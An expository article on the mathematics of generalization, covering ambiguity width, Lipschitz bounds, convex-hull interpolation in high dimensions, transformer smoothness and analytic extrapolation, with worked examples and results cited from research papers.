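# When Training Data Determine a Model's Behavior on New Inputs, and When They Do Not

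## What it means for training data to determine behavior

A machine-learning model is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a passage of text, and returns an output, such as a label or the next word. An engineer chooses a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the outputs match a collection of examples, the training data. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives the standard small example, a classifier for cat pictures. Its input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a list of 784 numbers, and its output is the probability that the image shows a cat.

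Training examples make up a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If a pixel can take 256 shades, there are about 10^1888 possible 28-by-28-pixel images, and a large training set has a few million. The trained function returns an output for all of them. It is an *extension* of the data, meaning a function on all inputs that agrees with the training data on the training inputs. Training data determine the behavior on a new input when every acceptable extension gives the same output there. Most of the difficulty is in defining which extensions are acceptable.

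Engineers usually check a model by setting aside some examples before training and counting the model's errors on them afterwards. These held-out examples and the training examples both come from the training distribution, which is the probability of each kind of input appearing in the collected data. A held-out test gives a good estimate of the average error over that distribution, but a much less reliable estimate of the error on rare inputs. If a model fails on one input in 10,000, a test of 10,000 random examples has a 37 percent chance of containing no failures. The test may contain nothing relevant to an off-distribution input, meaning a kind of input that the training distribution produces rarely or never.

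The common rule of thumb to trust interpolation and distrust extrapolation is unreliable in both halves. With a single numerical input, the two are easy to tell apart. A model trained on temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees, for example, interpolates at 15 and extrapolates at 45. Explaining why the rule is unreliable requires a way to measure how much of the model's behavior the data leave undetermined.

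### Ambiguity width

A function is a candidate if it fits the data within a chosen tolerance and satisfies a chosen set of assumptions, such as being a straight line. The *ambiguity width* at an input is the largest difference between any two candidates' outputs there. If the width is zero, the data and assumptions together allow only one output at that input.

Suppose the function is a straight line that must pass within 0.1 of two data points, y = 0 at x = 0 and y = 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the permitted lines range from 0.4 to 0.6, a width of 0.2. At x = 5 they range from 4.1 to 5.9, a width of 1.8. If the fit must be exact, only the line y = x is permitted, and the width is zero everywhere. If parabolas are also allowed, every curve y = x + c·x(x − 1) fits both points exactly, whatever the number c. At x = 5 the curve's value is 5 + 20c, so the width is infinite there, as it is at x = 0.5,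 between the data points. A third exact data point at any other x fixes c and makes the width zero again.

Mathematicians study the same construction under the name of optimal recovery. In *Optimal Learning*, Binev, Bonito and colleagues (2022) start from a "model class", the set of functions that prior knowledge allows. They keep the functions that match the data and look for the smallest ball that contains them. The radius of that ball is the smallest error that any method can guarantee. For a numerical output at a single input, it equals half the ambiguity width, because the safest guess is the midpoint of the permitted values. This assumes that the true function belongs to the model class. Binev and colleagues point out that without a model class, the error can be arbitrarily large for any prediction.

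A small increase in the tolerance can greatly increase the radius. In a toy case from the same paper, the unknown is a point in the plane and the data give only its horizontal coordinate. The permitted points form a square of side 1 with a thin horizontal line extending to the right. If the reading is 0.1 to the right of the square, exact data leave only one possible point, which is on the line. With a tolerance just under 0.1, the radius is still under 0.1. At a tolerance of 0.1, the square's whole right edge also fits the data, and the radius jumps to 0.5. Anyone reporting a width should therefore state the tolerance and also try a slightly larger one.

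Applied statisticians call a collection of nearly equally good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as the models whose error lies within a chosen margin of a satisfactory reference model's. The published measure closest to ambiguity width is the "viable prediction range", which *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) defines as the lowest and highest risk that models in such a set assign to one person. The paper gives an example of two classifiers that perform almost equally well and make the same yes-or-no decisions, but one assigns a particular case a 9.3 percent risk and the other 40.0 percent. On a breast-cancer data set, 35.3 percent of the risk estimates could change by at least 20 percentage points among near-optimal models. These models were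 all logistic regressions, a narrow family, so the spread appears even under strong assumptions. No single competing model changed more than 3.6 percent of the estimates by that much. Different competing models change the estimates for different people, so comparing just two models can badly understate the width.

Their tolerance applies to average performance, which is weaker than a tolerance at every data point. An average error of 0.01 over 10,000 examples allows an error of 100 on one of them if the rest have none. The training data can therefore include a rare kind of input without determining the model's output on it.

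### One answer, the same answer, the right answer

Saying that data "determine" behavior conflates three questions: whether the data and the assumptions allow only one answer, whether training produces the same answer on every run, and whether that answer is the desired one.

The two-point example shows that these are different. When parabolas count as acceptable, the data leave infinitely many answers, but a procedure that always picks the flattest curve would return y = x in each of a hundred retraining runs. That agreement would come from the procedure's inductive bias, meaning its preference for some fitting functions over others. Retraining is still useful because disagreement between runs reveals underspecification, in which models score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Now suppose the true relation is y = x², which also passes through both points. Someone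 who assumes a straight line gets a width of zero and the same answer every time, but predicts 5 at x = 5, where the true value is 25.

Data can also determine the wrong behavior even when no assumption about the shape of the curve is false. If a model is trained on readings from a thermometer that runs two degrees too warm, more readings will shrink the ambiguity width but leave the two-degree error unchanged. Held-out testing will not catch the error, because the held-out readings come from the same thermometer. Neural networks do not prevent this by themselves. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues found that large networks could fit randomly assigned labels perfectly, though networks of the same design generalized well from real labels. The data determined the outputs at the training inputs in both cases, including when the labels were random and the outputs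 therefore meaningless.

### Two senses of "dense"

A theorem seems to imply that enough data will determine a model's behavior on new inputs. The theorem depends on a technical sense of "dense". In ordinary usage, a data set is dense when its examples lie close together. In mathematics, a set is dense in a region when every point of the region has members of the set as close to it as one likes. For example, the fractions are dense in the number line.

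If two continuous functions f and g agree on a dense subset of a region, they agree on the whole region, whatever their other properties. To prove this, let x be any point in the region. Because the subset is dense, it contains a sequence of points d₁, d₂, d₃, … that approaches x. By continuity, f(dₙ) approaches f(x) and g(dₙ) approaches g(x). But f(dₙ) = g(dₙ) for every n, and a sequence of numbers cannot approach two different limits, so f(x) = g(x).

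A finite data set in a continuous region is never dense in this sense, however many examples it has. Take any input x outside the data and let r be its distance to the nearest example. Define the bump function

b(z) = exp(1 − 1/(1 − |z − x|²/r²)) when |z − x| < r, and b(z) = 0 otherwise.

For any input x outside the data, there is an infinitely differentiable function b that equals 1 at x and 0 at every data point. If f fits the data, then f + c·b fits them equally well and takes the value f(x) + c at x, where c can be any number. Assuming continuity, or even infinite differentiability, therefore leaves the ambiguity width infinite at every input outside the data.

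More data only make the bump narrower. With 1,001 examples spaced evenly between 0 and 1, a bump halfway between two neighbors has a radius of 0.0005, so its sides must have an average slope of 2,000 to change the output by 1. Continuity alone does not rule out such a bump, but it would be ruled out by a bound on the Lipschitz constant, which is the most the output can change per unit of distance.

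Real inputs are digital, so the possible inputs are finite in number and a complete table is conceivable, but for the small cat pictures it would need 10^1888 entries. Treating the inputs as a finite set also makes the assumption of continuity useless, because every function on finitely many separate points is continuous.

A better objection is that nobody expects such spikes in nature. The argument in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) does not rely on them. One of its examples has two candidates, x² and 4^(x−1). The curves meet at x = 1 and x = 2 and differ by at most about 0.26 in between, but at x = 10 they equal 100 and 262,144. Aguilar and colleagues prove a limit on how well any test confined to the training window can tell two such candidates apart. The limit depends on √n·ε/σ, where n is the number of readings, ε is the typical gap between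 the candidates inside the window, and σ is the noise in each reading. With their noise level of 0.2, no test can guarantee the right choice more than about 82 percent of the time with four readings, or more than 99 percent of the time with 25.

So data inside the window can separate these two curves. But a rival curve with a typical gap of 0.001 would take roughly 870,000 readings to reach the same ceiling, and for any sample size there are rivals closer still. This problem differs from the No Free Lunch theorem, which holds that no learning method beats another when averaged over all possible functions. Assuming smoothness is enough to escape that theorem, but it doesn't help choose between the two candidates here because both are smooth.

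### Where the assumption comes from

Training data cannot supply the assumption needed to extend them to new inputs. They consist of inputs paired with outputs and do not include the process that produced the pairs. Someone who hangs weights of up to 10 newtons on a steel spring will find that the extension is proportional to the force. Whether this continues at 50 newtons depends on the spring's elastic limit, which is known from metallurgy or from tests on other springs.

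An engineer could add the elastic limit of each spring to the training data, and the model might then learn to handle overloaded springs. It would do so on a further assumption, that limit, force and extension are related in the next spring as they were in the earlier ones. The assumption has moved up a level. Nor does a long record of good fit help by itself, because the record raises the probability of continued success only for someone who already assumes that processes of this sort tend to continue. Newtonian mechanics fitted the observations for a very long time and fails near the speed of light. (Philosophers will recognize the problem of induction.)

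Data can still rule out candidates, but the list of candidates has to come from outside the data. For example, if outside knowledge limits the candidates to a straight line and a cosine that never exceeds 1, a single exact reading of 1.5 eliminates the cosine.

### Why "interpolation" is a poor guarantee

Many people would supply the missing assumption by trusting a model wherever it interpolates. For inputs with many dimensions, the usual definition of interpolation uses the convex hull of the data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the data points. For dots on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Inputs inside the hull count as interpolation and those outside as extrapolation.

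By this definition, interpolation hardly ever happens in high dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points distributed uniformly in a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely lands outside the hull unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d data points, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 percent of the volume lies in the outer 5 percent of the radius.

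Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues ran ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, through a trained network that represents each photograph by 512 numbers, then kept a few of those numbers, chosen at random. When they kept 10 numbers, 90 percent of the test photographs fell inside the hull of about a million training photographs. The share fell to 26 percent with 20 numbers and 1 percent with 30.

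New images can fall outside the hull of the old ones even if all images lie on a thin curved surface within the space of all pixel values. In the paper's tests on artificial data, confining the data to a one-dimensional curve did not make new points more likely to fall inside the hull if the curve wound through many dimensions. Some other notion of "between", such as position along the surface, might serve better, but using it would require knowing the surface, which is another assumption.

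The hull fails as a guide in both directions. Image classifiers do well on test photographs that almost all lie outside it, so being outside does not predict failure. Being inside does not prevent it either, since a bump fits between data points as easily as beyond them. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove that for certain extremely smooth functions the error shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, even across a region larger than the one the data came from. What licenses a prediction is the assumption about the function. (Researchers also speak of an "interpolation regime", in which a model has zero error on its training data. That concerns fit and has no bearing on where a new input lies.)

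To judge whether a training set determines a model's behavior on a new kind of input, one can begin by listing the assumptions and the source of each. The next steps are to bound how much the output can change between neighboring examples and to work out how far beyond the data any stronger assumptions apply. For a neural network, one also asks what the architecture and training method add, and which input features vary across the examples. One needs to check small deliberate changes to familiar inputs separately, and to retrain the model, which can reveal ambiguity that a single model would not show. If the question concerns the model's goals or values, one also considers whether several goals fit the same training and whether narrow training may have changed behavior far from its subject. Any remaining range of possible behavior calls for new data, a better-founded assumption, or a limit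 on where people use the model.

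## Bounding behavior between data points when change is limited

A limit on how fast a function can change rules out the tall, narrow bumps that continuity alone allows. Suppose the function never changes by more than 10 per unit of distance, and two examples 0.001 apart have the same output. Any point between them is within 0.0005 of one of them, so the function's value there can differ from that output by at most 0.005.

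Formally, the Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L·d(x, x′)

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where d is the distance between them. The line y = 3x has L = 3. Some continuous functions have no finite constant. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, give the examples √|x|, which becomes arbitrarily steep near 0, and eˣ, which becomes arbitrarily steep as x grows. To bound behavior, it is enough to know that the constant is no larger than some number L.

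### The McShane–Whitney bounds

Suppose the data are inputs x₁, …, xₙ with exact outputs y₁, …, yₙ. Example i keeps f(x) within L·d(x, xᵢ) of yᵢ. All these restrictions apply together, so f(x) lies between

lower(x) = max over i of (yᵢ − L·d(x, xᵢ)) and
upper(x) = min over i of (yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ)).

The formulas carry the names of E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney, who published on the problem in 1934.

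No tighter bounds are possible without a further assumption, because the upper and lower curves are both acceptable functions. Each expression yᵢ + L·d(x, xᵢ) changes by at most L per unit of distance, so their minimum, the upper curve, does too. At a data point xⱼ, the expression for example j equals yⱼ, and no other expression is smaller because the data obey the limit. The upper curve therefore passes through every data point, and the same reasoning works for the lower curve. Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026) note in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer* that any weighted average of the two curves is also acceptable. So f(x) can take every value between them, and the ambiguity width is exactly upper(x) − lower(x).

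A simpler bound uses only the nearest example. Call it xₖ and let r be its distance from x. Then upper(x) ≤ yₖ + Lr and lower(x) ≥ yₖ − Lr, and subtracting gives

width at x ≤ 2Lr.

The output yₖ cancels, so an engineer can calculate this bound before collecting outputs. If a width of 0.2 is tolerable and L = 2, it is enough for each input of interest to have an example within 0.05 of it.

If f(0) = 0, f(1) = 1 and L = 2, then at x = 0.5 the upper bound is the smaller of 0 + 1 and 1 + 1, and the lower bound is the larger of 0 − 1 and 1 − 1. The output therefore lies between 0 and 1, a width of 1. The nearest-example rule gives a width of 2, which is correct but looser because it ignores the other data point. At x = 3, the upper bound is the smaller of 6 and 5, and the lower bound is the larger of −6 and −3, so the output lies between −3 and 5, a width of 8.

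Adding a third example, f(0.5) = 0.5, reduces the width at x = 0.25 from 1 to 0.5 but leaves the width at x = 3 at 8. More examples between 0 and 1 would not change that width. An example with output y at a point p below 1 gives an upper bound of y + 2(3 − p) at x = 3. But the limit on slope means that f(1) is at most y + 2(1 − p), so the bound from the example at 1, f(1) + 4, is already at least as tight. The lower bound works the same way. In more dimensions, data inside a region do not tighten the bounds outside it once the outputs on the region's boundary are known, because a straight line from an inner point to an outer one crosses the boundary.

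Simple functions can reach the extreme values at x = 3. The function x + max(0, x − 1) reaches 5 and x − 3·max(0, x − 1) reaches −3, though both equal x everywhere from 0 to 1. Both are also very small neural networks, since max(0, ·), called a ReLU, is a standard network component. More generally, *A Different Perspective on Out-of-Sample Generalization* (Winckelman and Foucart, 2026) proves that for any input outside the convex hull of the data, some network with a single ReLU is zero at every data point and nonzero at that input.

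When a single prediction is needed, *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) uses the midpoint of the two bounds, which minimizes the largest possible error.

Noise widens the bounds. If each reading can be wrong by up to ε, the nearest-example rule becomes 2(Lr + ε). Fitting noisy readings exactly can also make L misleadingly large: two readings 0.001 apart that differ by 0.1 through noise alone would imply a constant of at least 100. Sanjuan and colleagues therefore replace the readings with fitted values, chosen to minimize the average misfit plus a penalty proportional to L. They apply the method to pig farms, predicting the rate of successful births from recent weather and production records. (By a theorem called the law of robustness, a network generally needs many more parameters to fit noisy data with a small constant than to fit them at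 all.)

### Several outputs at once

The McShane–Whitney formulas handle one numerical output. If an engineer applies them separately to each of k outputs, the output vector could change up to √k times faster than the limit L allows. Kirszbraun's theorem, also from 1934, avoids this problem when inputs and outputs both use ordinary Euclidean distance. It shows that if a function obeys the limit L on some set of points, it can be extended to the whole space without exceeding L. The possible outputs at x are therefore exactly the points within L·d(x, xᵢ) of yᵢ for every i, and no two of them are more than 2Lr apart.

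The theorem can fail for other distances. Suppose the distance between inputs in the plane is the largest coordinate difference. The points (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1) are all 2 apart, and the origin is 1 from each. A function with L = 1 can send the three points to the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 2. Its value at the origin would then have to be within 1 of all three corners, but even the triangle's center is about 1.15 from each.

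### How many examples it takes

The fill distance h of a data set is the largest distance from any point of a region to its nearest example. The width is at most 2Lh throughout the region. The covering number is the smallest number of examples needed to achieve a given h.

Suppose the inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions, distance is again the largest coordinate difference, and h = 0.05. Each example covers a small cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1^d, so covering the unit cube takes at least 10^d examples. A regular grid achieves this minimum, which is 10 in one dimension, 1,000 in three, 10 billion in ten, and 10^784 for cat pictures with 784 pixels. Halving h multiplies the number by 2^d, and randomly drawn examples have to be more numerous than a grid because some land close together. A better calculation from the same assumption would not, in general, remove the need for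 this many examples, because when all the observed outputs are equal, the width at distance r from the nearest example is exactly 2Lr.

Real data often vary in far fewer independent ways than they have coordinates. Suppose a camera photographs one object on a turntable under fixed lighting. Each picture has 784 pixels, but a single angle determines all of them, so the possible pictures form a closed curve. If the curve has length 30 in the chosen distance, 300 examples spaced 0.1 apart along it leave every possible picture within 0.05 of an example. The number of independent ways in which data vary is their intrinsic dimension, here 1, and the number of examples needed for this coverage grows with that dimension instead of with the pixel count. The examples still cover the curve when it winds so much that new pictures fall outside the convex hull of the old ones.

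The benefit is limited to inputs on the curve. A picture taken under a different lamp lies off the curve, and however many pictures are added under the old lamp, the nearest example will be at least as far away as the curve is. Winckelman and Foucart similarly point out that limiting a model's volatility ensures small errors only in small balls around the training examples, and that realistic inputs may lie in the gaps between the balls.

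The number of grid points needed also falls if the output depends on only a few coordinates. If 3 of 20 matter, the grid needs 1,000 points instead of 10^20. Sanjuan and colleagues allow for this by using a weighted distance that can give a coordinate zero weight, and they choose the weights by prediction error. Giving a coordinate zero weight is a strong assumption, because it means the output never depends on that coordinate. This assumption can't be tested with data in which the coordinate hardly varied.

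### The margin rule for classifiers

A classifier usually computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The margin m at an input is the gap between the highest score and the next highest. If the margin changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is still at least m − L·r at distance r from that input, so the label cannot change within a distance of m/L.

In this rule, L limits how fast the margin changes, and the margin can change faster than the scores do. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the safe distances when L limits the scores instead. If L limits how fast the whole list of scores changes, measured by Euclidean length, the safe distance is m/(√2·L). If L limits each score separately, the safe distance is m/(2L), because the top score can fall while its rival rises. With m = 3 and L = 2, the original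 rule gives a distance of 1.5, and these two give 1.06 and 0.75.

The rule guarantees that the predicted label stays the same nearby, but this guarantees correct predictions only if the original prediction was correct and the true label also stays the same.

### Where the limit comes from

If the true relation changes at a rate of at most L_true and the network at a rate of at most L_network, the error at a new input is at most the error at the nearest example plus (L_true + L_network)·r, where r is the distance to that example. The first limit restricts what the right answer can be, and the second restricts what the network will output. Neither can replace the other, because a network can change slowly where the true relation changes quickly, and the reverse.

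The limit on how fast the true relation can change has to be assumed. Sometimes the assumption has a physical basis, as when we estimate where a vehicle was between two sightings and know its top speed. Data can show that a proposed limit is too low but can't confirm that it holds. In the example with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the constant must be at least 1, but it could be 2 or 2,000 if the function is steep somewhere between the readings. Many man-made relations have no finite constant. For example, a benefit with an income cutoff drops to zero when a person at the cutoff earns one more cent.

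Virmaux and Scaman (2018) proved in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* that computing the network's own constant exactly is NP-hard, even with full access to the network. This means that no known method is fast for all networks. Engineers usually calculate an upper bound layer by layer instead. When one function feeds another, the constant of the combination is at most the product of the two constants, so the engineer finds the most that each layer can stretch a difference and multiplies the results.

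The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far larger than the network's true constant because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

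An engineer can also search for the steepest slope directly, at the training inputs or elsewhere. Any slope found is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The table compares these methods on three small networks, two from Virmaux and Scaman and one from Khromov and Singh's *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023).

| Network | Steepest slope at the data | Steepest slope found by search | Layer-by-layer bound |
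|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers, 2 inputs (Virmaux and Scaman) | 10.0 | 17.1 | 19,248 |
| 10-layer classifier of handwritten digits (Virmaux and Scaman) | 38.3 | 107.8 | 4.5 million |
| Classifier with 2 inputs, 3 classes (Khromov and Singh) | 135.8 | 144.2 | 389 |

For networks with two inputs, a search can cover the whole region finely, so the middle column is close to the true value. Virmaux and Scaman's method, which accounts for misaligned layers, reduces the first bound from 19,248 to 2,463, which is still more than 100 times too high. For ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, Khromov and Singh found that the layer-by-layer bound exceeds the steepest slope at the data points by about 40 orders of magnitude.

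Khromov and Singh argue that the slope at the data is the better guide to how a network behaves near realistic inputs. For a smaller network of the same family, they blended the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes at the blends were less than twice as steep. But for the digit classifier, searching beyond the data found a slope almost three times as steep. Sampling is useful for comparing networks, but a sampled maximum cannot support a guarantee, because the steepest point may not be in the sample. The slope also has to be measured after training, since the steepest slope at the data grew 63-fold during training in one of Khromov and Singh's small networks.

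A bound that holds only near one input is often much smaller than a global bound. In tests on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16, *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) found local bounds well below the global one for small changes to an image and close to it for large changes. The margin rule also works with a local bound, but the safe distance then cannot exceed the radius within which the bound holds. Luo and colleagues note that exact local calculations are feasible only for small networks.

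### Transformers

Most language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, and attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. In standard attention, the weights depend on the dot products between vectors. Kim and colleagues proved that this version has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily large.

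A simplified case with three single-number tokens, 0, R and −R, shows why. When the first token is 0, its product with every token is 0, so all three get equal weight and their average is 0. If the first token increases slightly, weight moves from −R to R, and the weighted average rises by about (2R² + 1)/3 times the increase. That factor is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100.

The cause is that tokens are multiplied by one another. Softmax, the function that turns the products into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports measured values close to that limit, as high as 0.4995 in the language model Qwen3-8B and 0.4999 in the older GPT-2.

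*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the missing constant as a minor problem, because a real model has a finite number of possible inputs, which are therefore bounded. Transformers also rescale their vectors before attention, which limits their size. For vectors of bounded size, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) proved in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant of an attention layer grows at most in proportion to √n, where n is the number of tokens. On passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news stories, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4), a rate at which the constant doubles when the text is 16 times as long. On inputs they built to be difficult, the constant grew at the √n rate. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow even faster, apparently because the size of the vectors changed with the length of the text.

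A finite Lipschitz constant can still be too large to be useful. Each block of a transformer usually adds its result to its input, so even if the result has a constant of 1, the sum has a bound of 2, and 100 such blocks have a bound of 2^100, or about 10^30. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, calculated bounds for language models with 145 million parameters whose weights they had restricted during training. A model with a bound of 10 predicted the next token correctly 21.2 percent of the time. To match an unrestricted model's 39.4 percent, they had to relax the restrictions until the bound reached 10^264. With that bound, even a margin of 10 guarantees that the label stays the same only within a distance of about 10^−263 from the original text, and no other text is that close.

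The true constant of that model is probably far smaller. Its largest internal value on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, against 148,480 for the unrestricted model, so it was operating far from the worst case the bound allows for. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound for attention that depends on how the weights are distributed. The softmax step is steepest when the weight is split evenly between two tokens and nearly flat when one token has almost all of it. The tighter bound covers a single attention layer, and a bound for a whole model still has to combine many layers.

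### Choosing a distance for text

Every guarantee so far depends on the distance d, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between texts. The Levenshtein distance counts how many characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Deleting three characters turns "The patient has no known allergies" into "The patient has known allergies". If the correct score is −1 for the first sentence and 1 for the second, L must be at least 2/3 per edit. For a sentence 30 edits from the nearest example, the nearest-example rule then allows a width of 40, on a scale only 2 wide. A paraphrase with the same meaning can also be dozens of edits away. Luo and colleagues describe text classifiers with a guaranteed limit per edit, which is useful against typing errors but does not make the distance reflect differences in meaning.

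One can instead measure distances between the vectors that represent the tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement that turns one collection of vectors into another. This distance can compare sentences of different lengths, but it is zero between "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" unless the vectors also record position. A distance based on a model's internal representation of a whole text is likewise zero between any two texts that the model represents identically. A guarantee based on that distance would treat them as the same input even if they call for different answers.

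### From scores to actions

The chosen action can change abruptly even when there is a limit on how fast scores change. Suppose a program that manages files gives "archive" a score of 2.01 and "delete" a score of 2.00. If the score for "delete" rises by 0.02, the program deletes the file instead of archiving it. The margin rule still applies, but with a margin of 0.01 and L = 2, it guarantees the same choice only within a distance of 0.005. Choosing actions at random according to their scores makes the probabilities change gradually, but the actions themselves remain just as different. A 1-in-1,000 chance of deleting something at each step becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one deletion over 1,000 steps.

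Small differences can also build up over a long chain of steps. Because constants multiply when one step feeds the next, a process that can magnify differences by a factor of 1.1 at each step can magnify them almost 14,000 times in 100 steps. If every step has a constant below 1, differences shrink. But this calculation assumes that each step responds gradually to the one before, whereas a choice between separate actions can change abruptly. Once two runs take different actions, such as when only one of them obtains a file, they may be far apart from then on. Guaranteeing the same actions throughout would require a margin at every step large enough to absorb the differences accumulated by then.

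## Extending a function beyond the data with stronger assumptions

If we assume only a limit on the function's slope, the ambiguity width grows with distance from the data, and more examples inside a region do not reduce it outside that region. Under stronger assumptions, the values in one region can determine the values in another at any distance. For example, if the function is assumed to be a straight line, two exact points determine it everywhere. Other assumptions allow a much wider range of functions, but some of them work only if the data contain no error.

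### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, near every point p, it equals a convergent power series a₀ + a₁(x − p) + a₂(x − p)² + …. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic. According to the identity theorem, if two functions are analytic on the whole line and agree on any interval, however short, they agree everywhere.

To prove this, let h be the difference between the two functions, which is zero on the interval. Suppose h becomes nonzero somewhere to the right, and let p be the point up to which it stays zero. Every derivative of h is zero just to the left of p, so by continuity every derivative is also zero at p. The coefficients of the power series at p are multiples of these derivatives, so they are all zero, and h is also zero slightly beyond p. This contradicts the choice of p, and the same argument works to the left. The theorem does not apply to the bump function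 from the first section because that function is not analytic. At the bump's edge all its derivatives are zero, yet the function is nonzero just inside.

A finite data set does not meet the theorem's condition. As with the parabolas in the first section, we can add c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) to an analytic function for any number c. The new function is still analytic and fits the data at x₁, …, xₙ equally well, so the width is still infinite at every new input.

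Even readings at every point of an interval do not determine a function's values outside it if the readings contain small errors. The degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial T₁₀ stays between −1 and 1 for x between −1 and 1, but reaches 42 at x = 1.1, about 7,560 at x = 1.5 and 262,087 at x = 2. Adding one millionth of T₁₀ to a function changes its values inside the interval by at most 0.000001, but raises its value at x = 2 by 0.26. Subtracting the same amount lowers that value by 0.26, so a tolerance of one millionth gives a width of at least 0.52 at x = 2. With T₂₀ in place of T₁₀, the change at x = 2 is about 137,000. Because the degree can be arbitrarily high, the width is infinite for any tolerance above zero.

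A known bound on the function makes extrapolation manageable. Suppose the function is analytic and bounded inside an ellipse in the complex plane with foci at −1 and 1 that crosses the real line at −3 and 3. Let ζ(x) = x + √(x² − 1), and fit a polynomial of degree n to data between −1 and 1. Adcock and colleagues explain that the error from using a polynomial shrinks roughly like (ζ(x)/ζ(3))ⁿ, while the effect of noise grows like ζ(x)ⁿ. If the noise is one millionth, the best degree is about 8. Ignoring constant factors, the error is then 0.00003 at x = 1.1, 0.03 at x = 2 and 0.75 at x = 2.9. At x = 2, each additional correct digit in the prediction requires about four more correct digits in the data. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) therefore recommends fitting a polynomial of much lower degree than the number of readings, rather than one that passes through every reading.

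Many language models are analytic functions of their numerical inputs because their components are analytic. The identity theorem therefore applies to them, but it doesn't help in practice because testers have only finitely many readings, with rounding errors, and nobody has established a useful ellipse for such a model.

### A sine curve and its rival

The first five nonzero terms of the power series for sin(x) form its degree-9 Taylor polynomial, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the polynomial differs from sin(x) by at most about 0.007. At 2π it equals about 12 and at 3π about 796, while sin(x) is zero at both points. If each reading has noise of 0.2, the limit from the first section implies that a test using only readings between −π and π needs at least about 410,000 of them to guarantee choosing correctly between the two functions 99 percent of the time.

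Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noise-free values of each curve between −π and π, then measured their errors from π to 3π as a percentage of the true curve's average size. A network that took x as its input and was trained on the sine had an error of 0.3 percent inside the training range and 156 percent outside it. When it was trained on the polynomial instead, its predictions outside the range were off by 154 percent from the sine and 100 percent from the polynomial. The choice of training curve made almost no difference because a network of this type levels off to a constant outside its data, as Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*

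Giving the network sin(x) and cos(x) instead of x reduced its error on the sine outside the training window from 156 to 0.3 percent. Every x beyond π has the same sine and cosine as some x inside the window, so the network's inputs stayed within the range it was trained on. Pretraining can have a similar effect. TimesFM, a forecasting model trained on many other time series, continued the polynomial's data as a sine wave, with an error of 9.5 percent against the sine and 99.8 percent against the polynomial.

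The curves x² and 4^(x−1) from the first section give a cleaner comparison. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy data between x = 1 and x = 2 and extended them to x = 10. A straight line represents a power law when both axes are logarithmic and an exponential when only the y-axis is.

| Source of the data | Coordinates of the line | Error against x² | Error against 4^(x−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
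| x² | log x, log y | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| 4^(x−1) | log x, log y | 5.6% | 99.8% |
| x² | x, log y | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| 4^(x−1) | x, log y | over 9,999% | 12.8% |

In every row, the coordinates determined how the fit continued beyond the data. Inside the window, all four errors were between 1 and about 3 percent. The matching coordinates gave slightly lower errors, so the data contained some evidence about the source, but the fitting method could not use it.

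Sometimes a known law supports a choice of coordinates independently of the training data. Under Kepler's third law, a planet's orbital period is a power law in its distance from its star and the star's mass, so the relationship is linear in logarithms. Aguilar and colleagues fitted a linear model in these logarithms to planets closer to their stars than half the Earth-Sun distance, and predicted the periods of more distant planets with an error of 3.8 percent. A neural network with the same logarithms as inputs had an error of 61 percent, which shows that accurate extrapolation also depended on using a model that stays linear beyond the training data.

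A slightly wrong assumption can greatly increase a model's error outside the training window without worsening its fit inside. In a test on periodic functions, features with a frequency 10 percent too low gave an error of 0.258 outside the window, compared with 0.008 for the correct features and 0.554 for the raw inputs. Inside the window, the wrong features fitted better than the correct ones.

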